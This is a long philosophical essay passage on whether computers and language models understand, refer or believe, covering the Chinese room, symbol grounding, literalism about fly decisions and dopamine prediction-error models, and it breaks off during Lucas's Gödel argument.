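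The sense of absurdity is poor evidence too. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. It is hard to believe that the stadium understood Portuguese. But Cole asks us to imagine that each neuron in an English speaker's head is conscious. The neurons would find it just as hard to believe that they were producing someone who understood English by squirting chemicals at each other, and they would be wrong. The room is also misleading because of the scale of the work. Readers may picture a clerk with a phrase book, but if a program needs 100 billion multiplications to produce a word, a man doing one every second would take more than 3,000 years to produce it.

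### Putting the room inside a robot

Supporters of the robot reply accept Searle's conclusion about the man in the room but deny that it extends to a machine in contact with the world. People know what hamburgers are because they have seen and eaten them, or have heard about them from others who have. A computer that controlled a robot with a camera and arms could connect its symbols to things in a similar way.

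Searle first answered that the robot reply abandons strong AI, since understanding would then depend on something besides the program. He is right, and a computationalist who accepts the reply has to give up strong AI. Searle then imagined the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols the man receives now come from the robot's camera, and some of those he passes out move its legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

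This second answer again concerns only what the man knows. A critic can combine the two replies and say that the robot understands, whether or not the man inside it does. Searle considered this combination and conceded that if a robot behaved just like a person and we knew nothing more about it, we would find it irresistible to credit it with mental states. He thought we would change our minds if we learned that a formal program accounted for its behavior. Yet we still credit people with mental states when we learn that neurons account for their speech.

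Searle treated the two cases differently because he thought brains have the causal power to produce intentionality and programs do not. He compared asking what else might have this power to asking whether a chemical other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. But a chemist can test for photosynthesis by measuring what it produces, whereas Searle ruled out behavior as a test for intentionality and never said what to measure instead.

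### Original and borrowed meaning

Some early critics pointed out that the symbols in the room aren't meaningless, because they are Chinese. Searle answered by distinguishing two kinds of intentionality. A thought has original intentionality, which he called "intrinsic", because it is about something without anyone having to interpret it. A sentence or a map has derived intentionality, because it is about something only through the people who use it. Cappelen and Dever quote three remarks about thirst from his later work that show the contrast. When he says that he is thirsty, he reports a real desire to drink. When he says that his lawn is thirsty, he is speaking figuratively, because a lawn has no desires. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" literally means "I am very thirsty", but only because French speakers use it that way. Searle held that a computer's output, like the French sentence,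 has only derived intentionality.

Cappelen and Dever reply that the meaning of human thoughts is borrowed too. Alex, for example, can think that quarks come in three colors only because she learned the words from a community in which they already had a meaning. Even the contents of her perceptions come partly from outside her, since evolution selected her visual system to represent certain things. If borrowed content ruled out belief, she would have few beliefs or none.

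This defeats any version of the distinction based on where a content first came from. But we can also ask whether a content still depends on a reader. If everybody forgot French, "j'ai grand soif" would become a row of marks, but Alex's thought would be about quarks even if nobody could read it. For a machine, the test is whether its internal states guide its behavior because of the information they carry, whether or not anyone is watching. This is close to the technical definition of representation, and researchers can investigate it by altering the states and observing what changes.

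Searle would not have accepted this test because, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he identified original intentionality with conscious intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his 1980 argument does not directly support that link. The link also has to be loosened somewhat, since a person in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France. Anyone who still accepts it would have to find out whether machines are conscious before deciding whether machines believe anything.

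### The dictionary and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad defended Searle against the systems reply but favored a version of the robot reply. In 1990 he described what he called the symbol grounding problem. A woman who knows no Chinese might try to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. She would look up a word, find more Chinese words, look those up, and eventually come back to words she had already seen. She might learn a great deal about which words go together and still have no idea which one means "horse". Harnad concluded that at least some symbols must be connected to things through the senses.

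In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this idea to language models. They imagined two English speakers who send each other messages through an underwater cable while a highly intelligent octopus listens in. The octopus knows no English, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it can accurately predict how one speaker will reply to the other. It has never seen the things they discuss, so if it were shown a coconut and a rope, it couldn't tell which one the word "coconut" referred to. Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language likewise cannot learn what the words mean.

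Their conclusion sounds like Searle's, but their reason is different. Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding, while they argue that the octopus lacks a particular kind of experience, which someone could give it.

One reply is that many words don't get their meaning from things we can point at. Millière and Buckner report Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill's example of a perpetual motion machine. No such machine exists, so people must understand the phrase through its relations to other concepts, and text contains plenty of evidence of how concepts are related. The argument works well for "perpetual motion machine" and "justice" but less well for "horse". The woman with the dictionary could learn every relation between Chinese words and still not know which animal the word for "horse" refers to. Block's original theory of how such relations fix meaning also required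 the network of concepts to connect sensory inputs to behavior.

### Reference through other people

Cappelen and Dever also object to the test that the octopus fails, because people talk competently about many things they couldn't pick out of a line-up. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the standard example. Suppose all a student has heard about Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but a man called Schmidt actually proved it and Gödel stole the proof. When the student says "Gödel was a genius", she is still talking about Gödel, although her only description of him fits Schmidt. On Kripke's theory, she refers to Gödel because she got the name from people who got it from others, in a chain that goes back to when Gödel was named as a baby.

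Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen have argued that a language model's words could refer in the same way. The model was trained on text written by people who had been to Paris or had heard of it from others, so when it produces the word "Paris", its use of the word descends from theirs. Millière and Buckner stress that this argument requires the model to count as a member of the community of speakers. Kripke also required each new speaker to intend to use the name for whatever the previous speaker used it for, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Steffen Koch suggests that the model's design can take the place of this intention, since engineers built it to continue existing patterns of use. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement, because people sometimes refer to things involuntarily and children repeat names before they have any such intention.

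If Koch or Pepp is right, the octopus argument fails to show that a model's output is meaningless. A model's use of the word "Paris" is no coincidence, unlike that of an ant that happens to trace the word in the sand and so says nothing about the city. But a photocopy of a guidebook is also about Paris, because a causal chain links it to the city through the original, and the photocopier understands nothing. The theory of reference explains how words can be about Paris even when whatever produces them contributes little, so it gives little reason to say that the producer understands them. The philosopher Emma Borg likewise holds that the output of language models is meaningful, but that the models lack original intentionality, so it may make no sense to say they understand.

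### A name for something new

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald developed the comparison with copying into a view they call bibliotechnism. On this view, a language model is a cultural technology, like a library. Its output can be meaningful and even new, but all the meaning comes from the people who wrote the training text, just as the meaning of a library's books comes from their authors. The output can therefore be meaningful even if the model has no beliefs or intentions.

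They then raised a difficulty for their own view. Language models seem able to name things that nobody has named before, including parts of pictures they have just drawn with keyboard characters. Suppose a user asks for a castle drawn this way, and the model draws one and calls the left-hand tower "Brannoc". When the user asks for a flag on Brannoc, the model puts it on the left-hand tower. No human author ever used "Brannoc" for that tower, so the name cannot have inherited its reference from the training text. When a person coins a name for something, the name refers to that thing because she meant it to. If the model has no intentions, it is hard to say why "Brannoc" names the left-hand tower and not the right.

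The model could use its invented name correctly in a second drawing before anyone had read the first. That makes it hard for a defender of the library view to say that the user fixes the reference by reading the label and accepting it. According to Millière and Buckner, Lederman and Mahowald's own solution is to ascribe beliefs and intentions to the model if this is the most manageable way to explain its behavior. That is very close to Dennett's view of belief, and it gives up the claim that the model needs no mental states. Pepp proposes something less than an intention, a basic ability to have a particular object in mind, which a model might get from processing its inputs and its own earlier text. Either way, the model contributes something that a library does not. The example is small, but it is more useful than another argument about the octopus because researchers can check how consistently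 models use the names they invent and which internal states are responsible.

### States selected to track the world

While reference by inheritance concerns a model's words, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière are concerned with its internal states. Training on text prediction selects these states much as evolution selected the frog's fly detector. But it selects them for predicting words, so a state that responds to "Paris" would seem to have the function of tracking the word, not the city. Mollo and Millière argue that later training, especially on people's preferences, can give states the function of tracking things in the world. If people rank accurate answers above inaccurate ones, training will favor states that help the model get facts about Paris right. Those states would then be mistaken if the facts were different, just as the frog's state is mistaken about a bee.

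Schüle (2024) takes the opposite view in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*. He thinks this later training mainly controls what a model outputs and does little to change its internal representations, and he points out that earlier GPT models had similar abilities with meaning before they were trained this way. Even if he is right, an existing state could acquire a new function through this training, provided that the training would have weakened the state if it had led to wrong answers. Natural selection can likewise preserve an old part because of a new use, as it did with feathers, which probably appeared before flight.

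A more serious problem is that people reward answers that seem true to them, so the training may select states that track what people believe about Paris. Some training avoids this by rewarding a result that doesn't depend on opinion. If engineers reward a model only when it has found the file, there is a much stronger case that the states they strengthen are about files.

### Creatures with something at stake

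Other critics think that thought requires a life, which computers lack. One of the first was Hubert Dreyfus, Searle's colleague at Berkeley, who attacked the optimism of AI researchers in a 1965 report, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", and then in the book *What Computers Can't Do*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he denied that explicit rules could capture human understanding, which depends on intuition and on a background that people have never put into words. Schank's restaurant script, for example, would need a further rule for a customer who has lost his wallet, another for a customer who faints, and so on, while a person copes with such cases without having learned a rule for any of them. The objection was strong against programs of that kind, but it is weaker against language models, because their engineers don't write the rules and a network can learn regularities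 that nobody has stated.

In *Rage against the machine*, the philosopher Alva Noë argues that people think because things disturb them. Someone learning the piano has to adapt her hands and posture to the keyboard. She finds this hard, resists, and makes music out of the struggle. Speakers similarly misunderstand each other, argue over words, and so gradually change the language. A child may be sick with nerves before a chess match, and Noë thinks a game in which this could never happen would not be a human game. He says computers make moves in games that matter to us but have no concerns of their own.

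In a comment on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2024), Siddharth Muthukrishnan reconstructed the argument:

1. Human thinking is "entangled", meaning that people cannot separate what they do from their reflection on why and how they should do it.
2. The processing in computers is not entangled.
3. Nothing thinks or does anything unless its thinking is entangled.
4. So computers do not think or do anything.

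Muthukrishnan objected that the third premise is far too strong, because it implies that people aren't thinking during much of what they do. A woman adding up a bill does not usually wonder whether arithmetic is worthwhile. Noë says that conflict need only be possible, so he could answer that she might start to wonder at any moment. But if possibility is enough, the second premise becomes doubtful. A language model can question the wording of a request or propose better wording. If it can also name a tower "Brannoc", it is not quite true that computers invent no new language.

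The point about concerns survives this criticism. A living creature must eat and avoid injury or it will die, so things can go well or badly for it whatever anyone else wants. Cappelen and Dever answer that things can go badly for ChatGPT too, because it has the goal of answering questions, and someone could frustrate that goal by deleting it or training it on false information. Its trainers gave it the goal, but parents also give their children many goals, and these still belong to the children. However, frustrating a child's goal hurts someone who, unlike ChatGPT, had needs before she acquired it. An open window can frustrate a thermostat's goal, and nobody thinks this is bad for the thermostat. Showing that ChatGPT has a goal is therefore not enough to show that it can be harmed.

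It's less clear why *belief* should require needs. A deeply apathetic man who no longer cares whether he eats still knows that Paris is in France. Noë could reply that the man acquired his beliefs during a life in which things mattered to him. That would make needs part of how people acquire beliefs, and a machine might acquire them another way. The argument is much stronger for wanting, caring and worrying, since it is hard to say what worrying would be if nothing could go badly for the worrier.

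### What sensors and tools would change

A system that receives camera images can learn to match the word "coconut" to a coconut, which Bender and Koller's octopus could not do. Sensors and tools also help answer an objection from Murray Shanahan, who holds that a system has beliefs about our world only if it can revise them in light of evidence from that world. Cappelen and Dever reply that a text-only model can already do this. Told that a bag holds 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, ChatGPT was 99.9 percent confident that a marble drawn at random was red. When told that the marble was small, it lowered its confidence to zero. People, too, learn many facts only by being told. But a model that only reads has to rely on what the user says about the marble, whereas a model with access to a computer can check for itself whether a file exists.

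Searle's argument applies to such a system just as it did to Schank's program. A camera outputs numbers, and a man in a room could process them without knowing they came from a camera. The argument therefore doesn't depend on any particular limitation of today's machines. Searle accepted that it would also apply to a perfect simulation of a Chinese speaker's brain, and he imagined the man running one by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse. Every version also has the same weakness, because the evidence is always that the man doesn't understand.

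The argument from need also still applies, because a camera gives a machine more information but nothing to lose. Engineers could do more to meet this objection than to meet Searle's. For example, they might build a robot that has to find its own power and repair its own parts, and that stops working permanently if it fails. Noë would then have to say whether a flat battery could matter to the robot as hunger matters to an animal. Searle would still say that the robot understood nothing if it ran on a program.

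## The view that the words themselves should be revised

Searle and Noë took human understanding as the standard and asked whether a machine could meet it. Other philosophers think the present meanings of mental words should not settle the question, because people were using these words long before anyone knew much about brains, insects or computers. Just as chemists changed what counts as gold, researchers might find that *decide* applies more widely than people thought, or that *believe* is too crude a word even for people.

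### One model for people and flies

The philosopher Carrie Figdor defends this view, which she calls literalism, in her 2018 book *Pieces of Mind*. She holds that biologists already use psychological verbs literally, so *decide* refers to the same capacity in a fruit fly as in a person. This is a claim about meaning, and Figdor allows in *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)* that the biologists' statements could all turn out to be false. She compares deciding with seeing. People know what vision is from their own case, but a mantis shrimp really sees, though its eyes are very unlike ours.

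Figdor's main evidence comes from mathematical models. In *2. The Evidence*, she explains that a model consists of equations and an interpretation of their symbols. Scientists often try a model on a new kind of thing, but they cannot choose whether the data will fit. She concludes that a good fit is strong evidence, though not proof, that the new thing has the capacity the model describes, however little it resembles a person.

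Her chief example is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff developed from experiments on simple choices between two answers. Suppose a woman watches dots on a flickering screen and has to say whether they are moving right or left. They are in fact moving right. In a simplified version of the model, she decides as follows:

1. She starts with a running total of 0.
2. At each moment she takes a sample of the evidence. A sample that favors "right" adds 1 to the total, and one that favors "left" subtracts 1. Because of the flicker, some samples are misleading.
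3. She answers "right" if the total reaches +2 and "left" if it reaches −2.

If her samples favor right, left, right and right, the total goes 1, 0, 1, 2, and she answers correctly after four samples. In general, if each sample is correct with probability p and the thresholds are +a and −a, then

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵃ)

and the average number of samples is a(2P(correct) − 1)/(2p − 1). The table gives the results for a clear screen and a blurred one.

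| | Threshold of 2 | Threshold of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear screen (p = 0.8) | 94% correct, 2.9 samples | 99.6% correct, 6.6 samples |
| Blurred screen (p = 0.6) | 69% correct, 3.8 samples | 84% correct, 13.4 samples |

Blurring the screen makes her slower and less accurate. She can recover some accuracy by raising her threshold, but then she takes much longer. In the full model, the total changes continuously instead of in steps. Its average rate of change is called the drift, and the random fluctuations around that average are called the diffusion. The model also adds a fixed time for taking in the picture and pressing the key.

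In *FoxP influences the speed and accuracy of a perceptual decision in Drosophila* (2014), DasGupta, Ferreira and Miesenböck reported that the model fits fruit flies. They trained flies to distinguish two concentrations of an odor, then made the concentrations more alike. The flies took longer to decide and made more mistakes, in close numerical agreement with the model. Flies with a mutation in the gene FoxP took longer still, especially when the task was hard, but were no more accurate. The gene is active in only about 200 neurons, according to ENN's *Are fruit flies smarter than we thought?*

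Figdor bases her argument on the familiar argument that other people have minds. I know that mental states cause my behavior, other people behave much as I do, and the simplest explanation is that they have mental states too. Similarly, the drift-diffusion model describes how I make decisions, it also fits the choices of others, including fruit flies, and the simplest explanation is that it describes the same process in all of us. She makes a parallel case for neurons, whose firing fits a model of learning from prediction errors.

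### Does the argument assume what it should prove?

García Rodríguez (2020), in *Cognition beyond the human domain*, points out that, by Figdor's own account, the experimenters in the fly study assumed that flies make decisions, rather than trying to show it, and asked whether the mutation affected how flies make them. If we already accept that flies decide, the model's fit gives us reason to think that they do so by accumulating evidence. But the fit does not remove doubts about whether flies decide at all, because something could behave like a decision-maker without being one.

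Figdor answered that her case rests mainly on scientific practice, and that nobody can blame scientists who extend a model to flies for assuming that the flies do something cognitive. García Rodríguez (2020), in *Reply to Figdor*, agrees about the scientists, who were not trying to find out what *decide* applies to. But García Rodríguez objects that Figdor was trying to find this out, so she cannot simply adopt their assumption.

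He is right that simplicity alone does not establish her conclusion. The mere possibility that another process has the same mathematics as deciding would not refute it, but she still needs to show that the process the equations describe is deciding.

### What a shared equation shows

One of Figdor's own examples suggests that this is hard to show. Biologists use the Lotka-Volterra equations to describe how the numbers of rabbits, x, and foxes, y, change over time:

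rate of change of x = αx − βxy

rate of change of y = δxy − γy

Rabbits multiply, but foxes eat more of them when the two meet more often. Foxes increase when they eat well and otherwise die off. Both populations therefore rise and fall in cycles, with the foxes lagging behind. Economists have used the same equations with employment in place of rabbits and wages in place of foxes. When jobs are plentiful, wages rise; high wages cut profits, so firms hire fewer people, and then wages fall again. The fit is evidence that wages and employment share a feedback cycle with foxes and rabbits, but it does not support calling wages a *predator*.

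Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a Literalist*, makes the same point about traffic. Equations for the flow of liquids also predict the flow of cars, but traffic is not a liquid. The drift-diffusion equations themselves apply to lifeless things that make no decisions, such as a speck of dust between two walls, pushed to the right by a slight draft while air molecules jostle it at random. They give the speck's chance of hitting the right-hand wall first and the average time it takes.

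Figdor anticipated such cases. According to Drayson, Figdor says that if the model fitted a body of water, this would be some evidence that the water makes decisions, but scientists would have good reasons to reject that conclusion. Drayson replies that scientists may also have good reasons to reject the conclusion that flies make decisions. Psychologists also have models in which human decision-making involves setting a goal, recalling options from long-term memory and choosing a strategy for comparing them, and nobody has successfully applied those models to flies.

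Flies are a better case than the dust because the process in the fly depends on the odor and guides where the fly goes, whereas the speck's position is not about anything. Researchers can also slow the process with a mutation in one gene. And many human decisions lack the features on Drayson's list. A woman who steps left around a puddle has not recalled a set of options and chosen a strategy for comparing them. It is reasonable to conclude that people and flies share the capacity to gather evidence until they have enough to act on. It is less clear whether that capacity should be called *deciding*, because people use the word both for stepping around a puddle and for resolving to emigrate.

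García Rodríguez suggests that no single feature is required for a mental word to apply. Apples are typical fruits, while cucumbers are not sweet and are not eaten as dessert, but cucumbers have enough of the other features to count as fruits. On this view, a fly could literally decide without having every feature of typical deciders. Figdor accepts this as compatible with literalism. A drawback is that if we heard that something decides, we would no longer know which of these features it has.

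### Old words in thinner senses

Machery (2020), in *What do plants and bacteria want?*, explains the biologists' meaning differently. He thinks most of them are extending senses the words already had, and these senses may refer only to behavior. Someone who says that a hen "prefers" the left-hand bowl may mean that she eats from it more often. A botanist who says that a root "prefers" damp soil could be using the word in the same behavioral sense.

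In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, Figdor objects that nobody has given a principled reason to read *decide* as a word for behavior in flies but for a mental process in people when the same model covers both. She also rejects the idea that flies have a diluted form of the human capacity, since this assumes that the human form is the standard. A review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes an option she omits, that the capacities may differ without either being a lesser version of the other. For example, scientists discovered echolocation in bats and later found that people may have it too, though people do it differently.

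We can choose between Machery and Figdor by again asking which conclusions speakers draw from the word. If the botanist would also expect the root to give up some nutrients to reach the damp soil, *prefers* keeps some of its usual role when she uses it. If she thinks it is irrelevant whether the root would make that trade, Machery is right about her use of the word. He and Figdor may each be right about different words and different scientists.

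Some resistance to literalism may also come from the assumption that mental properties come as a package, so that anything with preferences must also have feelings. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel criticizes this assumption in *Against the mind package view of minds* (2020). If he is right, it is less absurd to say that a worm prefers something. But his criticism is also a problem for Cappelen and Dever, who inferred from ChatGPT's answers that it has beliefs and goals, on the grounds that such capacities are connected.

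### From organisms to software

Figdor confines her argument to living things. She calls this restriction "empirical, not conceptual or logical" and says that advances in AI may end it. She doesn't mention life in any step of her argument, so if the drift-diffusion model fitted the speed and accuracy of a program's choices, she would have the same kind of evidence for the program as for the fly.

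The drift-diffusion model might not fit a typical language model, which does about the same amount of computation for every token. If the language model has to answer with a single word, it takes no longer over a hard question than an easy one, so its answers would lack the pattern that the drift-diffusion model was built to explain. A system that first writes out intermediate text, known as a chain of thought, can take longer over harder questions, which makes it a better subject for the experiment.

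Figdor (2023) argues in *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Cognition?* that whether software has cognitive abilities depends on how scientists define them. In what she calls the cybernetic scheme, cognition is information processing by a system that uses feedback to pursue goals, whatever the system is made of. Memory in this scheme is a change in a system's internal structure that comes from experience and alters its later responses, so a machine can literally have it.

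In what Figdor calls the phylogenetic scheme, scientists define memory the way they define a forelimb. Bats' wings and monkeys' arms are versions of one trait, which biologists identify by its position in the body and how it develops, and trace through evolutionary history. Software has no place in the tree of life, so under this scheme a program's memory can't count as a version of the trait people have. Figdor argued in an earlier paper, *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?* (2022), that scientists should use this scheme when they compare species. She regards both schemes as legitimate and leaves open how they will turn out to be related. Literalism about flies could be true under either scheme, but literalism about language models needs the cybernetic one.

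### Whether anyone has beliefs

Literalists keep the old words and apply them to more things, but Paul and Patricia Churchland thought that science might have to give up some of those words. In his 1981 paper "Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes", Paul Churchland argued that folk psychology, our everyday talk of beliefs and desires, is a theory about what causes behavior, and that it may be false. Chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released, but later chemists concluded that it did not exist. Churchland thought that science might likewise conclude that beliefs do not exist, because folk psychology explains almost nothing about sleep, learning or mental illness, has hardly improved since ancient Greece, and fits poorly with neuroscience.

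If he was right, "the programmer believes the file exists" is as false as "the model believes the file exists". The word *believes* would not refer to anything in either sentence, so it would be a mistake to ask whether it refers to the same property in both.

Critics often reply that Churchland refutes himself, because he must believe his own theory. He answered that this objection assumes folk psychology is true, which is what he disputes. The success of folk psychology is a better objection. Two friends who agree to meet at a station at noon next Tuesday can each predict where the other will be, and no neuroscientist could do as well by studying their brains. Failing to explain sleep is also no great fault in a theory of why people act.

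In 1990 the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued more specifically that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, people have no beliefs of the kind that folk psychology describes. They trained a small network to judge sixteen sentences, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. Its knowledge of all sixteen was spread over the same connections, so they could find no separate part to identify with the belief that dogs have fur. Chalmers (2025) disagrees in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, holding that a system can have beliefs even if its design contains no separate part for each one. The network's wiring threatens Fodor's view, which requires a separate sentence in the head for each stored belief, but it doesn't threaten the existence of beliefs if they are patterns in conduct, as Dennett thought.

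The dispute over eliminativism has since subsided. Drayson explains that in the 1980s both sides assumed a direct link between scientific claims about mental properties and the truth of everyday statements about belief. Philosophers now have other ways to understand scientific theories, some of which do not support that assumption.

### Belief without its human features

Chalmers accepts that *belief* and *desire* may be crude terms, but he would refine them instead of giving them up. His generalized propositional attitudes are states that represent the world as being a certain way, or that aim to make it so, and they need not have the other features of human belief and desire. AI researchers already have less loaded words for such states, including *models*, *goals* and *probabilities*. A thermostat may have no beliefs, but it represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims for 70. The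 contents of these states are also more general, since a mouse's inner map of its surroundings can be accurate or inaccurate even if no sentence expresses it.

He thinks people need some such notion to understand AI systems, because knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough. If researchers find that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition is not enough either, because a system that represents a certain group as often being refused loans may be recording a fact about the world or pursuing a goal.

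Chalmers expects one principle to carry over from people: a system tends to do what would achieve its goals if its model of the world were correct. If a language model has the goal of opening a file and represents the file as being in a certain folder, we can expect it to look there. But we cannot conclude that it hopes to find the file or would be surprised if the file were missing.

He thinks the word *belief* already covers several notions, which he labels belief₁, belief₂ and so on, and that arguments over which one is really belief are partly about words. The F-belief that Grzankowski and colleagues described could be one of these notions. But whether a given system has the states that a particular notion requires is still a question of fact.

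Some may object that if thermostats have generalized attitudes, finding them in a language model tells us very little. Chalmers can agree, since he wants to explain what systems do, and the interesting question is then which attitudes a model has and how many. A bigger problem is that he has not yet stated exactly what makes a state a goal or a model of the world, which he says will take work. Unstable answers are also a problem. When a language model's answer changes with the wording of a question, he suggests treating the model like a person who neither quite believes nor quite disbelieves something. This is plausible only if such cases are fairly rare, as Dennett's view also requires.

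### New words for machine concepts

Chalmers wants better words for attitudes, such as believing and wanting, while Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, want them for the concepts that a machine uses. They argue that because people and machines divide up the world differently, people should coin words for the differences.

One of their examples is the 37th move in the second game of the 2016 match in which the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move was very unlike the usual play of top human players, and AlphaGo went on to win the game. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the move may have been prompted by a general pattern on the board that players have no concept of, let alone a word for. They also cite research in which four leading chess grandmasters learned new ideas taken from the program AlphaZero, which suggests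 that people can learn some of the concepts they lack.

Their other main example shows the danger of using an old word. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a neural network whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would say that it tracks sentimentₘ, with *m* for *machine*. The subscript is a reminder that this is probably not quite what people mean by sentiment, and that researchers still have to find out how it differs.

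A useful new word must also have the right degree of detail. Nobody needs a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table, and *thing* is too vague to convey much. Words also combine, as *house* does in *houseboat* and *courthouse*. Hewitt and colleagues have trained a language model to respond to invented words placed in ordinary sentences.

"We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary" considers the objection that people could describe any machine concept in existing words. The paper grants that this may be possible, but replies that the descriptions could be very long, and that people would find it hard to talk about houses if they had to define a house each time. This is a good reason to coin words, but it shows only that the existing vocabulary makes understanding AI harder, which is a weaker claim than the title's. The paper also recognizes that naming a concept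 is not the same as understanding it. For example, a Go player who learned a name for the pattern behind move 37 would still not know when to play such a move.

### What each change would cost

Research on memory in birds illustrates the choice between these policies. Psychologists first defined episodic memory as a person's memory of a past experience. Experimenters then found that some food-hiding birds of the crow family can recall what they hid, where and when. The psychologist Endel Tulving denied that this was true episodic memory, which he thought requires a kind of awareness of one's own past that only people have.

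Some researchers proposed widening the term by dropping Tulving's requirement. Figdor notes that this made the concept apply to more species but made it less useful. Someone who hears that a jay has episodic memory may wrongly expect it to relive burying a worm. Others write of "episodic-like memory", from which readers can tell that they shouldn't expect too much, but not what is missing. Figdor objects to such labels because using them means taking the human version as the standard and ranking other species below it. A new word would avoid both problems, but nobody could draw conclusions from it until someone explained it, and it would hide what jays and people have in common.

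The programmer has a similar choice when she describes her model to a colleague. If she says that it *believes* the file exists, he can predict that it will try to open the file. He may also expect it to hold the same view tomorrow or to care about being wrong, though she may have no evidence for either. If she says that it *represents* the file as existing, he can still make the prediction and is less likely to expect the rest. If she says that it is in "state 4417", he will not be misled, but he cannot predict anything. An old word with a stated qualification is therefore usually best for states that guide action much as beliefs do. A new word has the fewest drawbacks where no old one comes close, as with the pattern behind move 37.

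## How far computational models describe human thought

New words for machines would not settle whether computational models explain how people think. Suppose a girl says that 7 × 8 is 56. She may be remembering the answer or adding up eight sevens, and models of both processes predict that answer. To find out which model describes her, a psychologist needs a case where their predictions differ. For example, if someone interrupts her halfway, she should be able to report a running total of 28 if she is adding, but no running total if she is remembering.

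### Dopamine and prediction error

Research on reward provides one of the best cases of a computational model that passes such tests. In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning, a method by which a program learns to predict rewards by repeatedly correcting its own predictions. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued in *Science* that certain neurons deep in the brain, which release the chemical dopamine, signal the size of the correction. This correction is the reward prediction error:

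δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V is the future reward the learner expects in a given situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. After each step, the learner adds a fraction α of the error to V(now).

Suppose a monkey sees a light and a second later gets a drop of juice worth 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let γ be 1 and α be 0.5. The monkey is partly trained, so V(light) is 0.6. The monkey cannot tell when the light will come on, so just beforehand it expects nothing.

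1. The light comes on. The error is 0 + 0.6 − 0 = 0.6.
2. The juice arrives, and no more will follow. The error is 1 + 0 − 0.6 = 0.4.
3. The value of the light rises to 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8.

After many trials V(light) approaches 1, and the error moves from the juice to the light.

| Stage of training | Error at the light | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| untrained | 0 | 1 |
| partly trained | 0.6 | 0.4 |
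| fully trained | 1 | 0 |
| fully trained, but no juice comes | 1 | −1 |

Schultz's recordings from monkeys matched this pattern. At first the neurons fired in a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. After training they fired at the signal and no longer responded to the juice. If no juice came, their firing dropped below its usual rate at the moment the juice was due. A neuron that only registered juice could not have responded this way, because nothing had happened at that moment.

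Schultz had made many of these recordings before anyone applied the formula to them, so the formula also needed to pass new tests. One test adds a redundant signal. If the light already predicts the juice perfectly and a tone now accompanies the light, the error when the juice arrives is 1 − 1 = 0, and the animal should learn nothing about the tone. Animals do learn very little in this situation, and in 2001 Pascale Waelti, Anthony Dickinson and Schultz found that monkeys' dopamine neurons barely responded to the redundant signal. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and her colleagues supplied the missing error by making rats' dopamine neurons fire just as an expected reward arrived. The rats then learned about a redundant signal that they would otherwise have ignored. Some direct evidence also comes from people. In 2009 Kareem Zaghloul and his colleagues recorded from patients who played a card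 game during surgery for Parkinson's disease, and found that neurons in the same part of the brain fired more after unexpected wins than after unexpected losses.

Recent experiments have challenged the theory. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and her colleagues gave mice sugar water at random times. According to the theory, the dopamine response should have shrunk as the mice came to expect sugar in that place, but it grew. The researchers proposed that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning, and that the animal then looks back for what came before them. Lechen Qian and colleagues argued in 2025 that a prediction-error model can explain such results if it describes the periods between rewards better. Other work suggests that dopamine has several functions. Francesca Greenstreet and her colleagues reported in 2025 that in one region of the mouse brain, dopamine tracks how far an action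 departs from the animal's habits, whether or not a reward follows.

Repairs like Qian's are legitimate, but a modeler who can freely change what the animal is supposed to be tracking can fit almost any recording. The theory is best supported where researchers have fixed these details in advance and then altered the signal, as Steinberg did. That evidence also partly answers Floridi and Nobre, whose examples of models that neuroscientists take too literally include reinforcement learning, the family of methods the formula belongs to. The brain has to contain quantities related as the formula requires, so that changing one changes the others accordingly, but it doesn't have to write down numbers and subtract them.

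### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

Learning to expect juice is simple, and some philosophers have argued that other kinds of thinking are beyond any computational model. In 1961 J. R. Lucas claimed that Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem proves this about mathematical thinking. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994.

Gödel's theorem concerns formal systems, which derive theorems from axioms by mechanical rules. For any such system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, then F cannot prove G, and G is therefore true. Lucas's argument runs roughly as follows:

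1. Suppose that a program captures everything a certain mathematician could ever prove. The program's theorems then form a formal system, F.
2. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its own sentence G.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So she can prove something that F cannot, and the program does not capture everything she can prove.

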